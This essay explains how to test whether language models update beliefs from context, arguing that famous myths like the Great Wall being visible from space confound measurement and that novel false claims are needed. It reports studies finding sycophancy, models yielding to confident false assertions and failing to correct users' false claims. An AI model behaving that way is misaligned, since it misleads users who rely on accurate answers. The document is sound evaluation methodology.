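# Testing whether a language model updates its beliefs in context: why famous myths mislead and how to use novel false statements

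## What a false-proposition test is meant to measure

A false-proposition test checks whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, revises its answers when it receives evidence. The tester gives the model a false claim, supplies text that bears on it, and tracks the model's confidence in the claim as the text comes in. A fall in confidence is meant to show that the model responded to the evidence, but whether it does show this depends a great deal on which false claim the tester picked.

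### The procedure

A tester might open a conversation with a language model by stating that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. The tester asks for the probability that this is true, then shows the model a paragraph on how narrow the wall is and asks again. The tester repeats this with other passages, such as an astronaut's report, and plots the answers against the number of passages. The answers might be 15, 9, 5, 3 and 2 percent. A fall like this is usually called confidence decay.

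Several published experiments use similar procedures. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked a model a question with a numeric answer, told it that a named news site gives a different number, and then asked again. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked the same question before and after a longer activity, such as a ten-round debate or reading a book. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried both asking for a percentage directly and asking how many times out of ten the model would call the statement true.

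Whether to repeat the question in the same conversation or in a fresh one is an easy choice to overlook. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent, for instance whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one. When each question went into its own chat, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the failure rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. So probabilities from two separate chats can differ even when the model has received no new evidence. Asking twice in one conversation mostly avoids this, but the model can then see its earlier number, which may influence the next one.

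### The Great Wall claim

The idea is much older than spaceflight. In a 1754 letter, the English antiquary William Stukeley wrote that the Chinese wall might be visible from the Moon. Henry Norman reported the same belief in an 1895 book, and the newspaper cartoon *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* repeated it in 1932.

The main problem with the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space is geometry. The average human eye can separate things about one arcminute apart, a sixtieth of a degree. According to Scientific American's *No, You Can't See the Great Wall of China from Space*, one of the wider parts of the wall is perhaps 10 meters across, which is about 0.1 arcminute when seen from the International Space Station, 400 km up. From the Moon it is a ten-thousandth of an arcminute, roughly like seeing a human hair from a kilometer away.

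Whether an object is visible from low orbit depends on more than its width. The eye is better at seeing very long, thin objects when they stand out from their surroundings, so astronauts can see desert roads and the wakes of ships. The wall doesn't stand out, because it is made of much the same material as the land around it and bends with the hills. Jeffrey Hoffman, who flew on five space shuttle missions, told Scientific American that he had spent a lot of time looking down at China and never saw it. Yang Liwei, China's first astronaut, could not see it either. Chris Hadfield said after five months on the space station that the wall is too narrow and follows the contours and colors of the landscape, according to Universe Today.

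Still, the claim is not false under every reading. The astronauts Gene Cernan and Ed Lu have said that the wall is visible from low orbit in good conditions. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) describes a photograph that Leroy Chiao took from the space station in November 2004 through a 180 mm lens, which shows small sections of the wall after a snowfall. Chiao had not seen the wall and was not sure that the picture showed it. So "visible from space" is false from the Moon, very nearly always false from orbit, and true through a long enough lens. A careful tester therefore specifies the viewer's height and the naked eye in the claim. Otherwise, a model's starting answer of 15 percent may reflect only doubt about the wording.

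How people write about the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space matters most for the test. Some older text endorses it, and Yang Liwei's flight led to talk in China of rewriting textbooks that did. But people who mention the claim today are usually correcting it. NASA calls it a "space-based myth" in the first sentence of its article, Scientific American puts the refutation in the headline, and encyclopedias list it under common misconceptions. A model trained on much of the public web has very probably seen the claim alongside its correction many times, including details such as the wall's narrow width, its low contrast with the ground, and Yang's report that he couldn't see it.

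Even the wording of an answer about a common misconception can hint at whether it is correct. TruthfulQA is a standard benchmark built from questions about such misconceptions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones without seeing the questions. Using only six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, the classifier reached 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the predictive power came from negation because, as they note, "no" is often simply the right response to a misconception.

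### Weights, context and belief

A language model draws on two sources of information, its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output, and what the model learns when training adjusts them is its parametric knowledge. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers a question, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The weights don't change while the model processes this text. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) apply the same distinction to ways of correcting a model. Editing the weights changes the model for all inputs, whereas adding information to one input leaves its answers to other inputs unchanged.

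The two stores can interfere with each other. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a prompt in which a user says he believes Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, then asks whether he believes it. The prompt contains the answer, but GPT-4o relied on its training data, which predated the award, and failed to confirm the belief. Across fifteen models of that period, accuracy on questions of this form was 92.1 percent when the belief was true and 54.4 percent when it was false. These models are old, but the mechanism matters here because parametric knowledge affected answers that should have depended on the context alone.

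Hase and colleagues defend using the word "belief" for language models with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument about raccoons. Whatever we call a raccoon's inner state, we predict its behavior by reasoning as if that state were a belief. Atwell and colleagues define a model's belief as the probability it gives when asked, which they treat as a behavioral commitment, and assume nothing about what underlies it. That definition is enough for a false-proposition test, provided we also count a model's readiness to act on the claim as evidence of belief.

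A model's stated beliefs and its actions don't always change together. When Geng and colleagues had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position less often than its choice of action, in 24.9 percent of cases compared with 40.0 percent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a starker case on logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it adopted that answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when they had to solve the problem with the proposal in view. A curve of stated confidence records only what a model says, so a tester who cares about actions has to measure those as well.

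### How far evidence should move a belief

The probability a model gives to a claim before it sees a piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that an astronaut who looks for the wall would report seeing nothing 20 percent of the time if it were visible and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Then a report of seeing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Someone who started at 50 percent (odds of 1) should end at odds of 1/4, which is 20 percent. A second, independent report of the same kind takes the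 odds to 1/16, or about 6 percent.

The two reports were equally strong, yet the first took off 30 percentage points and the second 14. For someone who started at 4 percent, the first report would take off only 3. This is why researchers often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio

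Each report now subtracts 1.39, wherever the belief started. If the beliefs are plotted as percentages, a model that starts near zero will hardly seem to react, and the curve will flatten toward the bottom even if the model gives every passage full weight.

The sum is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If one passage quotes Yang Liwei and the next is a newspaper story about what Yang said, the second adds almost no evidence, and a model that subtracts 1.39 again counts his statement twice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against this double counting by having a model update its forecast after each search and judge each new result in light of the earlier ones.

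Real models need not follow Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis write a model's final log-odds between two answers as its earlier log-odds times a weight, plus a term for the evidence. A model that obeys Bayes' rule has a weight of exactly one. On arithmetic problems they measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their earlier log-odds as soon as someone proposed an answer. If a model gave a yes-or-no claim a probability of 4 percent, a weight of 0.4 would raise it to about 22 percent before adding the evidence term. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from the same sum of prior and evidence, but lets the evidence term grow more slowly than the number of examples in the prompt, so late examples count for less than early ones.

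### In-context updating and who needs to measure it

A false-proposition test is meant to measure in-context belief updating, which is a change in a model's belief caused by evidence in the context while the weights stay the same. A simple way to try to produce this change is to paste the evidence into the prompt and ask again, but *BED-LLM* (2025) found that this often left a model with beliefs that contradicted that evidence.

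Newer results are better, at least for models that reason at length before answering. Filbry and colleagues generated worlds that each had eight classes of fictional proteins, and gave the models the prior, the exact probabilities behind every experiment, and the results so far. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from correct after a few experiments. With reasoning, recent open-weight models such as Gemma-4-31B got the posteriors almost exactly right. So models can update in context, sometimes very well, and a tester wants to know whether a given model is doing so in a given conversation.

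A user who discusses a plan with an assistant for an afternoon may end up with different advice from what the assistant would have given at the start, and would want to know whether an argument or just the amount of text changed the advice. This can happen even when no one is arguing with the model. Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2 percent of political questions after only reading long texts by political and historical figures.

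Companies that connect models to a search engine or document store also need this measurement, because these systems rely on the model giving good documents more weight than bad ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The models moved about as much toward a claim that made their answer worse as toward one that improved it. A source's popularity influenced them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much influence. In an accompanying survey of 299 American users, most said such failures would lower their trust in a chatbot.

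Language models also serve as judges, grading essays or weighing the two sides of a dispute. A judge should change its assessment in response to a good argument, but not in response to mere pressure. To distinguish these effects, Atwell and colleagues present the same evidence alone, with an unnamed person's prediction of a certain outcome, and with the same prediction from the user. Another person's opinion can be evidence, so some change in the second case is reasonable. Any additional change when the prediction comes from the user is a sign of sycophancy, or agreeing in order to please, which they found in several models.

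In the Great Wall test, the model's confidence in the myth fell from 15 percent to 2 percent as it read about arcminutes and astronauts. This drop does not show that the model updated on the evidence, because the answer was in its weights before it read the first passage, and so, very likely, was most of what the passages contained. The same five confidence values could come from a model that used the evidence or from one that the passages merely prompted to recall a famous myth.

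## Why a falling confidence curve on a known myth is ambiguous

In the Great Wall test, the model's answers fell from 15 percent to 9, 5, 3 and then 2 percent. To work out how much of that drop the evidence caused, a tester needs to know how far the passages should have moved the model and what else could have moved it.

### The evidence weight

Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who uses evidence in full. To describe a model that may use too little of it, or too much, multiply the log likelihood ratio by a factor w, the evidence weight:

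posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + w × log likelihood ratio

The value w is the observed change in log-odds divided by the log likelihood ratio. A model with w = 1 follows Bayes' rule, and a model with w = 0 ignores the evidence. If w is above 1, the model overreacts, and if w is negative, it moves the wrong way. For example, if a passage has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, a model that goes from 50 to 20 percent has w = 1, and one that goes from 50 to 33 percent has w = 0.5.

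In the Great Wall test, the log-odds fell by 2.16 between the first answer and the last, but we can't calculate w because nobody knows the passages' true likelihood ratios. If each of the four passages had an independent likelihood ratio of 1/4, the log-odds should have fallen by 5.55, so w is 0.39. If the passages mostly repeated one another and had a combined ratio of 1/9, w is about 1. The same answers therefore fit a model that used well under half of the evidence and a model that used all of it.

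With enough claims, researchers can get around this ambiguity by comparing a model's changes in confidence with how the claims turned out. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models thousands of biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They revealed up to sixteen experimental results one at a time and recorded the change in log-odds after each. Every model's changes were larger than the outcomes justified, although the gap was within the margin of error for one model they had trained on the task. The changes were about eight times too large for Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

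So a steep fall in confidence is not by itself a sign of good updating. The method also needs many claims, some true and some false, and the Great Wall myth is only one false claim.

### The floor effect

Suppose a model knows the myth well and initially gives it a 2 percent chance of being true. Contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should lower that only to about 0.5 percent, whereas the same evidence would lower a claim held at 50 percent to 20 percent.

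Most models output whole percentages, so they can't give the correct answer of half a percent, and such a small change is nearly impossible to measure. If the model outputs 2 percent again, the estimate of w is 0. If it outputs 1 percent, the estimate is about 0.5. If it outputs 0 percent, the log-odds are minus infinity and w has no finite value.

Rounding makes even the middle case uninformative. An answer of 2 percent can mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and an answer of 1 percent anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A reported fall from 2 to 1 percent is therefore consistent with any w from 0, where the model ignores the evidence, to about 1.2, where it overreacts. With the same rounding, a fall from 50 to 20 percent puts w between 0.96 and 1.04.

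Real answers are often coarser than whole percentages. Igoe and colleagues found fewer than 100 distinct values among the roughly 13,000 answers from each model that stated its probability in text. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the top of the scale can hide updates too. If the prior is already 100 percent, supporting information can't raise it, so nobody can tell whether the model took the information in. Jhang tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. Across 15 model set-ups, this cut the share of answers within five points of either end of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in some set-ups it also shrank the measured response to new information, by as much as 13.7 points. No way of asking will help much if the model's actual confidence in the claim is 2 percent.

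A flat confidence curve near the end of the scale is just as hard to interpret. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), three models stated confidence of roughly 98 to 100 percent on factual and technical questions, and these figures barely changed over five turns. The models' confidence may have been stable, or it may have had little room to rise.

### How recall can imitate an update

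The obvious remedy for a flat line at 2 percent is to talk the model into the myth first and then present the evidence. This first step is often easy. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one confident sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and their makers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4 percent of the time.

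The remedy creates a new problem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the opening prompt raises the model's confidence in the Great Wall myth to 90 percent. The model's trained prior, the probability it would give with nothing else in the context, is 2 percent. Suppose also that the model ignores every passage the tester shows it, so w = 0, and that its log-odds move halfway back to the trained prior at each turn, perhaps because the opening prompt matters less as more text follows it.

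The log-odds of 90 percent are 2.20 and those of 2 percent are −3.89. Halfway between them is −0.85, or 30 percent. Moving half the remaining distance on each of the next two turns gives 9 percent and then 4 percent. This decline looks like that of a model that found the evidence convincing, even though the example assumes the evidence had no effect.

A model that does weigh the evidence can produce exactly the same curve if the passages have the right strength, as the second row of this table of invented cases shows.

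| Constructed case | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known myth, w = 0, return to a prior of 2% | 90% | 30% | 9% | 4% |
| Known myth, w = 1, likelihood ratios 1/21, 1/4.6 and 1/2.1 | 90% | 30% | 9% | 4% |
| Novel claim, w = 0, return to a prior of 50% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| Novel claim, w = 1, same likelihood ratios | 90% | 30% | 9% | 4% |

Those likelihood ratios may look contrived, since they weaken in just the way the example needs. If all three passages had a ratio of 1/4, the confidence of a model with w = 1 would fall from 90% to 69%, then 36%, then 12%. In log-odds that is a straight line, whereas a return to a prior is a curve that flattens out, so the shape could in principle show which of the two is happening.

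I doubt it would in practice, because several ordinary things also flatten the line. Testers tend to lead with their best argument, and later passages often repeat earlier ones. Even when the pieces of evidence are equally strong, models may give the later ones less weight, as in the formula from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

With a novel claim, the two explanations predict different curves. If the model has no information about the claim and its prior is 50 percent, the same drift gives 90, 75, 63 and 57 percent, and confidence never falls below 50 percent however long the conversation lasts. A model that weighs the evidence still goes down to 4 percent. The tester has to measure the prior, because a model may find an invented claim implausible. If the prior is 10 percent, the drift gives 90, 50, 25 and 16 percent, and much of the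 ambiguity returns.

### Whether models really drift back

The halfway rule is only an illustration, but parts of the mechanism have experimental support. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same wrong sentence and the same question under two instructions. When told to use only the document, all five gave the wrong answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6 percent, while DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8 percent of the time. So GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had the trained answer after reading the contrary text, and a change of wording was enough to make them give it. A tester who asks "how likely is it really?" at every turn might accidentally have the same effect.

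These were separate runs, so they don't show that the trained answer returns by itself over a conversation. In another part of the experiment, the models gave their own answer and then saw a source that contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the source's answer for 95.3 percent of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7 percent of the best known. All five models except Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a clear gap of this kind. If the same holds for misconceptions, which Jeripity Venkata did not test, the pull toward the trained answer should be especially strong for a myth as famous as the one about the Great Wall.

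Confidence can also change when the new text adds no information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight models guess a city or an object from a series of hints, and sometimes replaced a hint with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. Whether the models' confidence rose because of the information or only because the conversation got longer depended on how confidence was measured. Asking the model whether the hints so far left only one possible answer separated real hints from filler better than the usual measures did. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on open-ended questions fell from about 87 to 78 percent over five turns of building on its own earlier answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant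 change overall.

There is some evidence, however, that text alone does not always weaken a belief. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed what two small models expected of a coin by adding a vector to their internal activations, without giving them any evidence. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 percent in Qwen3-8B. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the change in place. But these models had no belief about that coin from training to return to, and a novel claim is meant to create the same situation.

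### Why a regression does not settle it

Since a return to a prior has a definite mathematical form, it is tempting to test for it directly. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, did something similar for a different quantity, the gap between a model's outputs and those of a reference model over a long conversation. They regressed each turn's change in the gap on its current size:

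change = a + b × current level

A negative b means the gap tends to shrink when it is large, and the change is zero when the gap equals −a/b. They found that the gap settled at a stable level instead of growing without limit.

This regression correctly gives b = −0.5 and a resting level of 2 percent when applied to the log-odds in the constructed myth example. But it gives the same result for the model that weighed the evidence, because the numbers are the same. Noise can also produce a negative b. An answer that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, even if nothing is pulling the model toward a particular level.

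A related test relies on the fact that a Bayesian's current belief should not, on average, predict how it will change next. If you knew that tomorrow's evidence would lower your confidence, you should have lowered it today. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures this by regressing the change in a model's belief on the belief it started with. The slope was mostly positive, so models moved further toward whatever they already leaned to. A return to a low trained prior would produce a negative slope, because models that start higher have further to fall.

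But the principle holds only if the evidence could have either supported or undermined the claim. In a myth test, the tester chooses a false claim and passages that argue against it, so even a perfect Bayesian's confidence will fall predictably. He and colleagues avoided this by using questions such as forecasts, and they also required that a model couldn't answer the questions from memory. A known myth can't meet both conditions.

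The direction of the fall is more useful than its shape for identifying the cause. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked models through rounds of persuasion and found that when a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence fell gradually before the change. If the persuasion leads away from what the model learned in training, the fall can't be caused by a return to the trained prior. Social pressure could still cause it, and so could the measurement, because asking for a confidence score along with each answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

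### Three sources of the fall

A model's confidence in a myth can fall because the model uses the evidence, returns to its trained prior, or has memorized a refutation. It may have learned the refutation as a stretch of text, so that the wording of the claim or a phrase in one of the passages is enough to trigger it. For the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, that text might say that this is a common misconception, that the wall is too narrow, and that Yang Liwei didn't see it.

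Recalling a memorized refutation differs somewhat from returning to a prior. The refutation depends on particular words and can appear all at once, while the return in the example above is gradual and doesn't depend on what the new text is about. If the model writes out the refutation, that text also becomes part of the context and can lower the model's confidence in the myth the next time it answers.

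Riddles show how strongly familiar wording can trigger a familiar response. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last day to Monday, which removed the trick. On thirty pairs like this, nine models got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones, while 100 people got 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right.

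Fascendini and colleagues checked whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that had memorized a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled the altered riddles without it.

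The Great Wall myth has a true counterpart that works like the altered riddle. A camera in orbit with a long enough lens can photograph small sections of the wall. If a model also gives that statement a 2 percent probability, it is probably responding to the words "Great Wall" and "space" rather than to the statement's meaning.

Fact-checking systems provide a more direct comparison because researchers can remove the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a claim and cite the sentences that settled it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for several rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information", but models often kept their verdict. When the researchers deleted the sentence about where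 the rock band Queen was formed, one model cited an unrelated sentence and gave the same answer.

Some of this persistence may be legitimate, because the remaining text sometimes contained other support that the dataset's annotators hadn't marked. The wording of the claims may also contribute. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a claim's text alone, especially its negations, predicted the right label in FEVER, one of the datasets Deng and colleagues used.

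All three sources can act in the same conversation. A simple way to write this down is:

change in log-odds = w × log likelihood ratio + k × (trained prior − current log-odds) + r

Here the trained prior is also in log-odds, k is the strength of the pull toward it (0.5 in the example), and r is the amount a memorized refutation adds on the turn that triggers it. A curve with four answers gives three changes, but there are six unknowns (w, k, r and three likelihood ratios). Adding passages doesn't help, because each one adds one change and one unknown ratio. To separate the terms, a tester needs control runs and evidence of known strength.

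Even if confidence falls only when the passages are present, the model may not be responding to the strength of their evidence. A passage about the Great Wall's width may remind the model of corrections it saw in training. The passage then causes the fall, but how far confidence falls depends on what the model remembers, not on how strong the passage is. For a known myth, the strongest passages are also the best reminders, because they contain the same facts as every published correction.

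### What rejecting a myth does measure

One could object that this ambiguity doesn't matter much. The Great Wall is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon, so a model that ends up only 2 percent confident that it is visible is right, and a user who asks gets a good answer whether it came from the weights or from the passages.

I agree that this behavior is good and worth testing for, but it shows retained knowledge and resistance to assertion, and should be measured under those names. Retained knowledge means the model learned the right answer and can still produce it, even after a lot of other text. Resistance to assertion means the model doesn't abandon the right answer just because someone confidently contradicts it.

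Log-odds are a simple measure of the resistance. An opening prompt that takes the model from 2 to 90 percent has the same effect as evidence that is 441 times more probable if the myth is true than if it is false. A stranger's bare assertion is much weaker evidence than that. The size of this initial shift is therefore informative before the tester has shown any passage against the myth, whereas the later fall reflects several things at once.

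Knowledge and resistance need separate scores because a model can have one without the other. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared how models respond to a false claim when a user asks them to verify it and when the user asserts it while looking for information. Models often failed to push back on asserted claims that they could identify as false when asked to verify them. This gap was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models than for the others. When models did correct the user, they often mixed the correction with agreement, which made it easy to miss. They also pushed back less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

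Neither score shows how a model will treat evidence about something that wasn't in its training data. The two constructed models both went from 90 to 4 percent on the Great Wall, one by weighing the passages and the other by reverting to what it learned in training. Suppose a bridge closed this morning and a user pastes in the city's announcement before asking for a route. The first model will plan around the closure, but the second will send the user over the bridge because the bridge is open in its training data.

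## Checking whether the model already knows the claim

To measure updating, a tester needs a claim that the model can't judge true or false from its training alone. Guessing which claims qualify is hard, because a statement that is obscure to most people may be easy for a model to judge.

### How prior knowledge affects the results

In a *Scientific Reports* study, Jordan Rodriguez, Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona (2026) wrote 100 false statements, from plain nonsense such as "a square has five sides" to obscure claims, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the seven models affirmed the false statement in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses.

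GPT-3.5 had the highest rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, according to Digital Trends. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1 percent, DeepSeek-R1 was at 1 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B fell between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but accepted 18 of them after 50 repetitions. It switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement in 34 of its 100 conversations, according to the Financial Express article *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident*.

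The newest of these models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates. The difference between famous and obscure statements is more useful here. According to the university's own account, Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. Inc. Russia reports that the less clear-cut statements made up 18 percent of the list but 23.4 percent of the acceptances, which is about 1.4 times as many acceptances per statement as for the rest.

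Repetition adds no evidence, so the natural explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that models had seen less text about the obscure topics in training. But Inc. Russia describes these statements as ambiguous, and its examples, that coffee stunts growth and that all spiders are poisonous to humans, are not obscure. Loose wording may explain some of the extra acceptances.

Models already reject well-known falsehoods far more often than people do. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 popular myths, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 percent of them, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22 percent and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. They compared these results with two figures from an earlier study of psychology students, 51 and 63 percent.

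Koopman and Zuccon then had a model explain why each myth is false, and supplied that explanation as a document when they asked about the myth again. Three of the four models now rejected all 50 myths, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 24 to 8 percent. The explanations contained only what a language model could write from memory, but in a false-proposition test these results would look like good updating on a persuasive document.

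When the model-written passage argued for the myth instead, acceptance rose to 65 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, 51 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41 percent for GPT-4o, but stayed at 4 percent for Llama 4.

Other models are at least as good at rejecting common myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer.

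### Obscure to people, familiar to models

Researchers can try to avoid this problem by choosing specialist subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. A judge chose a statement, read a debate between two AI systems, and chose again.

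Before the debate, human judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general idea of the subject, so this figure does not show how a random sample would score. Without any such arrangement, the five commercial models chose correctly about 85 to 93 percent of the time, which left little room for a debate to improve their accuracy. After the debate, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

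Carro and colleagues wanted to compare judge models that began with true beliefs with ones that began with false beliefs. The models were mostly right, so the researchers wrote a general belief about the subject, true or false, into the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement only 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent.

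Injecting a belief into a model leaves the old knowledge in its weights, so Gemini's improvement is as hard to interpret as a falling curve on the Great Wall myth.

Well-known misconceptions were more useful as test material when models were worse at rejecting them. TruthfulQA came out in 2021, when large models often repeated misconceptions from their training text. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) graded misconceptions by difficulty, because some are much easier for a model to reject than others. Both collections use falsehoods that people had already publicly debunked, so neither is a good source of claims for measuring updating today.

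### Asking about the claim without context

A tester can begin by asking the model about the claim in a new conversation that contains none of the test passages. The model version, system prompt and settings should be the same as in the test, with web search and memory of earlier chats switched off. The prompt should also allow the model to answer that it doesn't know. Otherwise, a stated probability of 50 percent could mean either that the model has no information about the claim or that its training data contained conflicting accounts.

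Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They wanted to know whether synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated documents meant to implant a belief, also made models believe in unrelated things that don't exist. For this they needed names a model would recognize as real, names from fiction, and names it wouldn't recognize. They asked questions such as whether Orrenhaus Labs, a made-up company, is real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word of the answer.

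For more than half of the phrasings Nutter and colleagues kept, the two words together typically had less than 5 percent of the total probability, so the model would usually have continued in some other way. They therefore also collected full replies and had another model classify each one as asserting that the thing is real, asserting that it is fictional, or asserting neither. The two methods agreed closely on average, with a correlation of 0.97. But replies that assert neither are especially useful for screening, and a forced choice between two words hides them.

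#### Paraphrases

Testing a claim with only one wording can miss knowledge the model has. Nutter and colleagues tried fifteen ways of asking whether something is real and kept seven. "Does X exist in the real world? X is" separated real names from made-up ones by 93 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The opening "In truth, X is" did not separate them at all. The real names included Mount Everest and Albert Einstein, so the model obviously had the knowledge and the second wording failed to bring it out.

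Questions that presuppose the claim are particularly bad for screening. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood in five framings. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. On 16 of the facts, it accepted the falsehood when the question presupposed it but not in a framing that the paper labels "false premise". The reverse happened only once. A tester who used only the presupposing questions would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge it could produce.

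Phrasing the claim as a personal belief has a similar effect. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that all 24 models in a study systematically failed to correct false statements that began "I believe that". The Arizona researchers found more direct evidence that a model can affirm what it knows to be false. When they showed models their own mistaken answers and asked them to reconsider, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them, Llama 3 70B corrected 96 percent and GPT-3.5 corrected only 32 percent. If a model accepts a false claim, that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't know the claim is false.

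The tester should look at the most extreme answer as well as the average. Suppose a model rates five paraphrases of a claim as 48, 52, 50, 9 and 55 percent likely to be true. The average is 43 percent, which suggests that the model doesn't know the claim. But the wording that got 9 percent may have led the model to recall a refutation, and a passage in the test could do the same.

#### The negated form

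The tester should also ask for the probability that the claim is false, or that its negation is true. This separates disbelief in the claim from a general tendency to say no. If a model gives the claim 30 percent and its negation 70 percent, it leans against the claim. If it gives both 30 percent, it leans against whatever it sees. A simple correction averages the two answers after turning the second around:

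corrected probability = (p(claim) + 1 − p(negation)) / 2

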